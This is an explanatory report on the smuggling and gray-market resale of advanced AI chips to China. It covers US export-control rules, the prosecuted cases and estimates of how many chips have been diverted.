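# Gray and Black Markets in AI Chips, Computing Power and Models, and Whether AI Regulation Can Be Evaded

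## What are gray and black markets, and which AI rules do they threaten?

Since 2022 governments have tried to decide who may have the most powerful artificial intelligence. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, to China and some other countries. The European Union places extra duties on the developers of the largest models. Researchers have also drafted treaties under which states would limit AI training. All of these rules and proposals depend on governments being able to find the chips, computing power or models and keep them from people who aren't allowed to have them, and gray and black markets put that ability in doubt.

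A black market is trade that breaks a law binding at least one of the traders. A gray market is trade that is lawful or legally unsettled where it happens, but that defeats the purpose of a rule or the maker's terms of sale. Police can arrest a black-market trader they can find and reach, but a gray-market trader can carry on until the law changes.

### One chip in two markets

In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four men with sending hundreds of chips designed by Nvidia, the leading American AI chip company, to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025), the men allegedly used a fake real estate business in Tampa, Florida, moved the chips through Malaysia and never applied for the export licences that US law required. A business used this way is a front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden customer. Moving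 goods through a third country on the way to their real destination is called transshipment. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a user or place other than the one declared to the seller or the licensing authority. Transshipment and diversion often occur together, but many legal shipments pass through third countries, and a buyer can divert a server by selling it to a neighbour in the same country.

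Exporting chips in this way is a crime in the United States, but reselling them within China is not illegal there, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* describes a Washington Post reporter's visit in November 2026 to the Huaqiangbei electronics market in Shenzhen, where a seller made a few calls and quoted about $3 million for a server holding eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), by the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus, draws on interviews with middlemen, users and repair shops in the region and concludes that the trade Washington calls a black market is an ordinary market in China. The rules on bringing the chips into the country are less clear. China discourages and at times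 restricts purchases of American AI chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites several reports that officials often ignore the trade.

A single chip can leave the United States on the black market and be resold lawfully in Shenzhen a few weeks later. Goods can also be exported legally first and smuggled afterwards. Export rules bar the sale to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on its own. HBM is the stacked, very fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* relays the account of a smuggler who owns a small chip design firm. He says his firm makes processors too weak to need a licence and attaches South Korean HBM to them. Because the rules depend only on the processor's performance, the package can leave South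 Korea legally. Couriers then carry the parts in their luggage from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, where technicians melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the rest away.

A chip's legal status depends on the date as well as the place. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that on the same day in December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced a smuggling case involving Nvidia's H200 chip and President Trump signalled that approved Chinese customers would be able to buy that model. To judge whether an H200 found in a Chinese data centre is legal, an inspector therefore needs to know when it arrived and under whose licence.

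### Why the rules aim at chips

Developers of AI need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power (compute). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for regulating compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and can be copied cheaply without depriving anyone else of them. A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the file can pass it on. Know-how spreads just as easily, through published papers or engineers who move.

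Chips have several properties that help a regulator. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, so the training is hard to hide. Because chips are physical objects, officials can withhold them from someone, count them, and calculate what they are capable of. Only a handful of companies can design the chips, build the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, or run the factories. Sastry and colleagues conclude that a government could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce prohibitions.

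The argument is strong, but its parts hold at different points in a chip's life. Manufacturing is concentrated, but the chips then pass through many sellers. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors of banned chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chips become easy to detect once thousands of them are running in one building, but smugglers work before that stage, when the chips are in a crate in a warehouse or a memory stack is in a commuter's suitcase. Sastry and colleagues themselves list diversion and evasion among the limits of governing through compute, along with better algorithms that need fewer chips and dangerous specialised models that never needed many. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on somebody being able to check how a chip is used after its sale, notice its diversion through third countries and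 stop restricted companies from renting the same capacity, but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

### How US export controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. To export a controlled item, the exporter must obtain a licence, which is official permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. BIS may review applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial or case by case, so a licence requirement can amount to anything from a formality to a ban.

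A licence depends on the end user, the person or organisation that will ultimately use the goods. Sellers often deal with middlemen, so they may ask for an end-user certificate, a signed statement identifying the end user. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, advises companies to consider such certificates and to identify the end user of AI chips even when they sell to another American company. This advice is sensible after the Tampa case, but a front company will readily sign a false certificate.

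BIS restricts some organisations by name through its Entity List. Listed organisations may receive US-controlled goods only with a licence, which BIS usually refuses. For most of its history the list bound only the organisations named on it, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes an attempt to end this. From 29 September 2025 BIS applied the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, but in November, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the change until 10 November 2026.

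Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to certain goods made abroad, if they are the direct product of American technology or software or come from a plant that relies on American equipment. The rule has been extended several times to cover more foreign-made items, and Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes one of those extensions. It now applies to advanced AI chips whatever their destination. This gives the US a legal claim over a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, but it does not put American customs officers in either place. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, therefore lists cooperation between BIS and governments in the region among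 the conditions for closing the gap.

### Measuring a chip

Rules about "advanced" chips need a number. The US measure is total processing performance (TPP): the trillions of operations that a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

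1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 TPP

Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different levels of precision comparable. The H100 runs 16-bit operations at half the speed of 8-bit ones, but the bit length is doubled, so the score is the same. Since October 2023, the main threshold for control has been 4,800. A lower threshold of 1,600 applies to chips with a high performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a designer could avoid the controls by splitting a restricted chip into several smaller ones.

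Researchers who estimate smuggling prefer a unit that readers can picture, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a quantity of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. Epoch AI calculates it from 8-bit operations. The 400 older A100 chips in the Tampa case, which Epoch AI lists as Janford Realtor, come to only 126 H100e. Newer chips can count as more than one H100e each, so a raw count of smuggled chips can overstate or understate their computing capacity. The unit leaves out memory, so the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, counts as exactly one.

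### The US chip rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The 2022 test for whether a chip was restricted included the speed of its connection to other chips, and Nvidia released versions for China with slower connections and nearly the same processing power.

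On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced connection speed with performance density as a criterion for restricting chips. To catch transshipment, it also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, and applied it to the overseas branches of companies based in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 is half the main threshold.

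The most ambitious rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists its main parts: caps for many countries, an exemption for 18 allies and partners, control over the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, and an allowance of 26.9 million TPP a year for any single recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

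In April 2025 the Commerce Department also required a licence for the H20, but it lifted that restriction in July. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule allowing sales of the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers case by case. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that licensing data released by a congressional committee show approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. In the latest change, which took effect on 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and required licences for five more countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also extended the controls to chips in foreign data centres that rent substantial capacity to Chinese companies.

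### Four kinds of rule and one test

Export controls are only one kind of rule that people can evade. They restrict moving objects across a border, and people evade them by moving the objects anyway.

Authorities enforcing a ban on a service have no object to seize. With remote access, a customer uses chips in a data centre elsewhere without possessing them. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. This left Chinese companies with a large gray market in rented chips. Bans on access to finished models are difficult to enforce for the same reason. A barred user needs only an account in another name, and a barred rival can try distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities.

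Domestic duties apply to developers within the regulator's own territory. They often start at a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies to a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a total number of operations, whereas TPP is a rate. If an H100 sustains 400 trillion operations per second in practice (a reasonable assumption for 16-bit training), a company with about 3,200 of them would reach the threshold in 90 days. The regulator will usually learn of this from the company because, as Ansari observes, such regimes rely on self-reported figures and no independent technical check exists.

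International limits are still only proposals. Those in Ansari's survey include an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, chip registries and hardware caps on computation. A state might try to evade such limits, and it controls its own customs service and can keep inspectors out of its buildings.

The same test applies to all of them: how much leaks, at what price, after what delay, and whether enough leaks to cause what the rule was meant to prevent. The first three questions have provisional answers for US chip controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Shenzhen sellers asked $3 million to $3.4 million for a server that costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. The price premium, the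 amount by which the illicit price exceeds the lawful one, is therefore at least $2.4 million a server. Nvidia introduced Blackwell in 2024, and diversion of Blackwell servers began in April 2025, according to a US indictment that Epoch AI cites.

Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the controls, and they have more than one. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the 2022 and 2023 rules as a way to keep China from buying or making advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a wider aim of limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, the most capable models. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutes, most of which have ties to the government and the defence industry. That number is negligible for training a frontier model but may be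 plenty for a laboratory that wants to run a specialised military model. A duty to report training runs can still work if a few developers never report, because the regulator learns about the others, but a treaty to prevent even one dangerous training run fails as soon as one hidden data centre is large enough to carry it out.

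## How do banned chips reach China?

In the largest known smuggling cases, the goods are complete servers that a manufacturer sold to an apparently legitimate customer. Getting such a server to China involves a salesperson, an employee who checks the buyer, a freight company, customs officers in at least two countries and sometimes a government inspector. Any of them could report a suspicious sale, but each deals with only one stage, where the sale is often legal or looks legal.

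Most public knowledge of how banned chips reach China comes from American court records, which vary in how strongly they support a claim. An indictment contains accusations that a grand jury thought strong enough to justify a prosecution. A guilty plea is an admission, but only by the person who makes it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also put a company on its Entity List without proving anything to a court.

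### A company that can place the order

A smuggler first needs a company that can buy expensive hardware. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* (2025), Alan Hao Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when he began ordering Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips from a supplier in North Carolina. He ran the business from a vacant office suite with a fake address. By May 2025 he had bought or tried to buy chips worth $160.8 million. This is one of the best-established accounts of the route because Hsu and his company have pleaded guilty to smuggling.

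The supplier could have noticed that a dormant firm had suddenly become a large customer for AI hardware. But sellers check a customer's finances mainly to see whether it can pay, and Hao Global could. The US attorney in Houston said at a news conference that more than $50 million had reached Hsu from companies and individuals with ties to China, including a Hong Kong logistics company (KEDT, *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China*, 2025). Hsu's bank could see those transfers but not the goods.

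Other front companies had equally little business of their own. Janford Realtor, the buyer in the Tampa case, had never completed a real estate deal, according to prosecutors cited in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). A working computer company makes better cover, because its suppliers expect it to order servers in bulk. Greg Lui owned one, Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles. The FBI arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Everything that follows about Lui is an allegation.

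### The seller's checks

In 2023 and 2024, the period covered by Lui's indictment, American companies could sell advanced AI servers to buyers in Malaysia and Singapore without a licence from BIS, so the legality of a sale depended on the destination the buyer declared. Prosecutors say Lui and his associates gave manufacturers false documents naming users in those two countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*.

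STL.News' *California Man Charged in $300M China AI Chip Scheme* (2026) describes one order. In January 2024 Lui allegedly emailed an associate that a Malaysian transshipment company wanted 70 servers with restricted chips. The email included an export-compliance form in which the company acknowledged that US rules barred it from passing the servers on to restricted destinations. Later that month Lui ordered 27 of the servers from an American manufacturer for about $7.614 million, or some $282,000 each. They contained H100s, and if each server held the usual eight, the order came to 216 chips.

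Hsu had also acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence, and then exported them. Such a form protects the seller, who can show that it asked, and later helps prosecutors prove that the buyer knew the law. But it doesn't show where the servers are. To find out, the seller has to visit the declared site after the servers have been sold and delivered.

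Smugglers also need a willing seller. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, in which three people allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. They were charged with conspiracy, which prosecutors can prove without showing that any chips arrived.

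### Leaving the United States

A smuggler can lie about where the goods are going or about what they are. Lui allegedly lied only about the destination. IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* reports that, according to the indictment, the packing list for his 27 servers stated that they contained controlled processors which could not go to China without a licence. A customs officer in Los Angeles who read the list would have seen an accurate description of the goods and an apparently legal export, because the crates were going to Kuala Lumpur.

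Hsu also disguised the goods. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect his first purchase, worth $10.8 million, then sent shipping papers that described the chips as "Computer Servers". The chips left for Singapore on 25 November and went on to Hong Kong. Exports to Hong Kong need the same US licence as exports to the rest of China. An officer would have had to open the packages and recognise the parts to catch this.

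Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, a New York resident, with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", a company that does not exist. According to Covering Katy News, an undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day. A second man, Benlin Yuan, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips and told them not to reveal that the chips were going to China. KEDT reports that prosecutors linked both men to the Hong Kong logistics company behind some of Hsu's money.

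American agents can therefore break up a smuggling route once they know whom to watch. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta. In the wider investigation, authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. But prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of Hsu's chips reached China, nearly a third of what he had ordered or tried to order.

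### From the hub to the buyer

The customs officers who could open the crates in Malaysia or Singapore enforce their own country's laws, not American licence rules. For example, Singapore's investigation of Super Micro, the American server maker, concerns possible false declarations in the purchase of servers and related offences, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* (2026). A buyer who made no false declarations in Singapore might have broken only American law.

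Freight forwarders, companies that arrange transport for others, are better placed than customs officers to notice diversion. They handle shipments both into and out of the hub, so they can see that the declared end user is not keeping the goods. But they earn their fees whether or not the goods are diverted, and some appear to be part of the trade. Prosecutors allege that two shipping companies in Malaysia paid Earthmade, the supplier, more than $176 million between January and October 2024. Shipping companies normally receive money for carrying a customer's goods, so a bank that compared these payments with the companies' usual business might have questioned them.

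In March 2024, one of Lui's alleged associates told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China. If the email is genuine, the official knew about the diversion within about two months of the order. The American indictment followed two and a half years later.

The last link is the broker, who finds the Chinese customer, often before anyone orders a server. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the conspirators and brokers with customers in China discussed how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Other servers reach traders, like those in Shenzhen, who resell them openly.

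There is much less evidence about the final users than about the sellers. In the announcement of Lui's arrest, an FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. STL.News points out that prosecutors describe the recipient of the 27 servers only as a China-based buyer. That order makes up about 2.5 per cent of the alleged total. The $176 million in payments covers much more of the total, but prosecutors will have to prove what the money bought and where those goods went.

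Lui faces one count each of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors asked the court to hold him without bail because of a "serious risk" that he would flee (The Straits Times, *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*). The Los Angeles Times could not reach him for comment. In response to the arrest, Nvidia called smuggling "a losing proposition" and said its work with law enforcement had led to prosecutions (NDTV Profit, *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*).

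### The Super Micro indictment

An outsider such as Hsu has to deceive the seller, but in March 2026 prosecutors charged three men who they say worked on the seller's side. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, the general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker and "fixer". The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) identifies the company linked to the three men as Super Micro, which is not a defendant.

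According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang, two of the manufacturer's own managers, told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The manufacturer's compliance staff had to approve the sales, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user. This kind of check relies on a company's managers wanting to know the truth about the customer.

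According to the indictment, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say "massive quantities" went to China, but the only diverted amount their announcement specifies is at least $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. Those were the last weeks before companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for Southeast Asia too. A rush to beat the deadline would explain the pace, though the dates alone don't prove it.

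To hide that the servers had left, the conspirators allegedly filled a warehouse rented by Company-1 with thousands of non-working replicas. When the manufacturer audited the warehouse in August 2025, its compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. According to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia. An inspector can count boxes and copy serial numbers without discovering that a machine is a replica, but switching on a few of these would have shown that they did not work.

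The US Commerce Department planned its own inspection for December. The day before, a surveillance camera recorded Sun and others using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so they could move them between boxes and dummy servers. During the visit, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions. These inspections are the closest the US government comes to seeing the hardware for itself along the route, but the advance notice gave the people being inspected time to prepare the room.

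Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Reports that month of a conviction in the case refer to this plea, and no jury has reached a verdict. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November and says it requires him to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. A judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

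The case against the others remains open. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave his trial date as 2 November 2026, but on 1 December EconoTimes gave his next court date as 3 May 2027. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, remains a fugitive. Tom's Hardware also reports that investigators traced the servers through a company in Thailand to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies having received banned Nvidia hardware.

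Super Micro has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two. In August it said an independent review had found that its current senior management did not know of the alleged scheme, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, which cites the *Taipei Times*. That finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left the board. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that the company had given its investigators only limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive in Singapore and had cooperated fully with the American and Taiwanese authorities.

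Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, also indicted nine people on 24 August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes. The accused reportedly include Nvidia employees (Dent, 2026, *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*). The American indictment concerns older models, the B200, H100 and H200, so if the Keelung prosecutors are right, the route carried newer chips too.

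### Megaspeed: a buyer that has data centres

Company-1 allegedly had to fill a warehouse with replicas because it had no real use for the servers. But a cloud company installs thousands of processors and rents them out, so a very large order is normal for it. This makes the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, much harder to judge from the outside.

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025, company conducts probe* (2026). It took its present name in March 2023, when all its shares passed to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. By November 2023, she was no longer a director, and the shares belonged to an entity owned by Singaporean businessman Tan Yong Pong. A short seller, an investor who profits if a share price falls, later published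 a Megaspeed employee's claim that Huang was still the boss. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025.

Megaspeed's assets rose about 90-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, to almost $3 billion. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg later described it as Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. According to published counts, the imports totalled at least 136,000 processors, of which Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000. Later press reports claim larger flows.

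Import records show what arrived in a country, while a supplier's catalogue lists only what somebody has located and recorded, so the difference of about 50,000 is not necessarily the number of smuggled chips. Processors might be missing from the catalogue because Megaspeed had put them in storage, installed them at a site that Nvidia had not checked, or sent them to China. An inspector would need serial numbers and access to every site to find out which. Megaspeed says it has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its processors.

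Several authorities suspected Megaspeed long before they said so publicly. The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list the next month, and the Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025, partly into possible false declarations about server purchases. Its investigators questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected that she had played down her role at the company, but concluded that they lacked enough evidence that she had committed a crime.

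On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, during a crisis over the relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users or uses, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. BIS did not say that diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that its business is legitimate and lawful, that the claims against it rest on no verifiable evidence, and that it has cooperated with BIS inspections.

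Adding Megaspeed to the Entity List may change less than the timing suggests. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that it would have almost no effect on the company's purchases of Nvidia processors, because BIS had left out a special designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disputes this. The foreign direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips, and selling them to a company such as Megaspeed in Malaysia or Singapore has required a licence since 19 November. The listing adds a presumption that BIS will refuse the licence, though Megaspeed may still be able to buy weaker foreign-made chips and networking parts.

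None of this recovers the processors Megaspeed already owns. BIS left that problem largely to other governments, and Malaysia said it would advise its data centre operators not to provide space or services to the seven companies. If the operators follow that advice, Megaspeed could have trouble running the servers it has installed in Malaysia.

### Deception before the server exists

A front company can also order new chips from a factory, made to a hidden customer's design. Huawei, the Chinese technology group, has been on the Entity List since 2019, and since 2020 US rules have barred the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from producing Huawei's advanced designs without a licence. Front companies nevertheless obtained more than 2.9 million dies of Huawei's design from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, before another plant packages it with memory. Huawei's Ascend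 910C processor combines two large dies, so the number of finished AI processors is lower than the number of dies.

TSMC makes chips from design files that other companies send it. A front company submits the hidden customer's design as its own, takes delivery of the dies and passes them on. TSMC is the only outside party that holds the whole design, so it could notice when an obscure client orders a very large die that looks suited to AI. But the file does not reliably show who created the design. TSMC also has a commercial reason to keep its customers' designs confidential, which makes it harder to ask others whether they recognise one.

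Engineers can take apart a finished Huawei processor and identify the factory that made the die, so, unlike in the server cases, the evidence of a link to TSMC does not depend on a witness. But no court has confirmed the total of 2.9 million, and finding a TSMC die in a Huawei product does not show that anyone at TSMC knew where it was going. TSMC has said that it stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

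Chipmaking machines have also reached China through third countries. Applied Materials, an American maker of these machines, sent equipment to its subsidiary in South Korea, which shipped it on to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020, and the shipments had no US licence. Applied Materials needed no front company or false buyer, because it had its own subsidiary in South Korea. BIS announced in February 2026 that the company would pay about $252 million to settle the case. The penalty is administrative, and no court has convicted the company over the shipments.

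## How many chips are smuggled, and how much do they matter?

Epoch AI counts about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), in publicly alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025. The true number could be lower, because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. But it is more likely to be higher, because the count omits smuggling that neither investigators nor journalists have found.

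Public records reveal far less. C4ADS searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that it believes smugglers diverted between 2023 and 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy 48 servers at the price Greg Lui allegedly paid in January 2024. C4ADS warns that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", so any total has to be an estimate.

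### Estimating what nobody recorded

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, published an early estimate in 2025. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

The range comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from its plausible range and calculates the total, to show how widely the totals vary. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies, order large numbers of chips directly from server makers and re-export some of them. Nobody knows how many such companies exist or how much they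 order, so CNAS chose ranges for both, using press reports where it could.

CNAS also looked at the Chinese market, where it found 132 listings for restricted chips on three online marketplaces. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, those for servers offered about 1,200 chips on average and those for separate cards about 400. These figures implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. A Chinese start-up founder had independently guessed that the country held more than 100,000. CNAS calls the listings patchy and probably unreliable. Several brokers may advertise the same servers, and brokers who can find chips on request may claim stock they don't have.

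### Counting at both ends of the route

Every smuggled chip has to leave lawful trade somewhere and reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI makes a separate estimate at each end.

The export-side estimate starts with the 282,000 H100e of alleged diversions. It lowers this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides it by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that becomes known to authorities or journalists. If they find one smuggled chip in four, the real total is four times the number they found.

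Epoch AI estimates the Chinese side of the trade by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, when reporters published less about the market. In the model, most vendors sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and a few sell more during the months in 2025 when the United States blocked sales of the H20. Typical values of 75 vendors and 1,560 chips each give about 117,000 chips a year. Some buyers avoid the open market and arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82 per cent of the trade, which raises the total to about 143,000. One or two very large vendors could push the total much higher.

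The export-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) through 2025, and the Chinese-side estimate has a median of about 700,000. Epoch AI's simulation averages the two estimates for a combined median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks because they share sources. Both include five of the same cases and draw on the same newspaper investigations, and Epoch AI took most of its figures for vendors from CNAS. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives another estimate, but it also projects the trade forward from CNAS's figure for 2024. If the journalists who interviewed Chinese vendors in 2024 misjudged the size of the market, all of these estimates contain the same error.

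| Median estimate (90% interval) | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| H100e, total | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

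The estimates differ more in computing capacity than in number of chips because Epoch AI assumes a newer mix of chips. It thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than one H100.

### The detection rate

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI used research on other hidden offences, which suggests that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than drug smugglers, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can find earlier shipments in the company's old invoices.

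A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on this one number. Epoch AI treats the allegations as about 80 per cent accurate:

282,000 × 0.8 ≈ 226,000 H100e

Dividing by the detection rate gives the total:

- at 10 per cent, about 2.3 million H100e
- at 25 per cent, about 900,000
- at 80 per cent, about 280,000

All three lines use the same court records and press reports. The highest estimate is eight times the lowest because the assumed detection rate is an eighth as large. Overestimating the detection rate can also cause a larger error than underestimating it. Lowering the rate from 25 to 10 per cent adds about 1.4 million H100e, while raising it from 25 to 80 per cent removes about 620,000.

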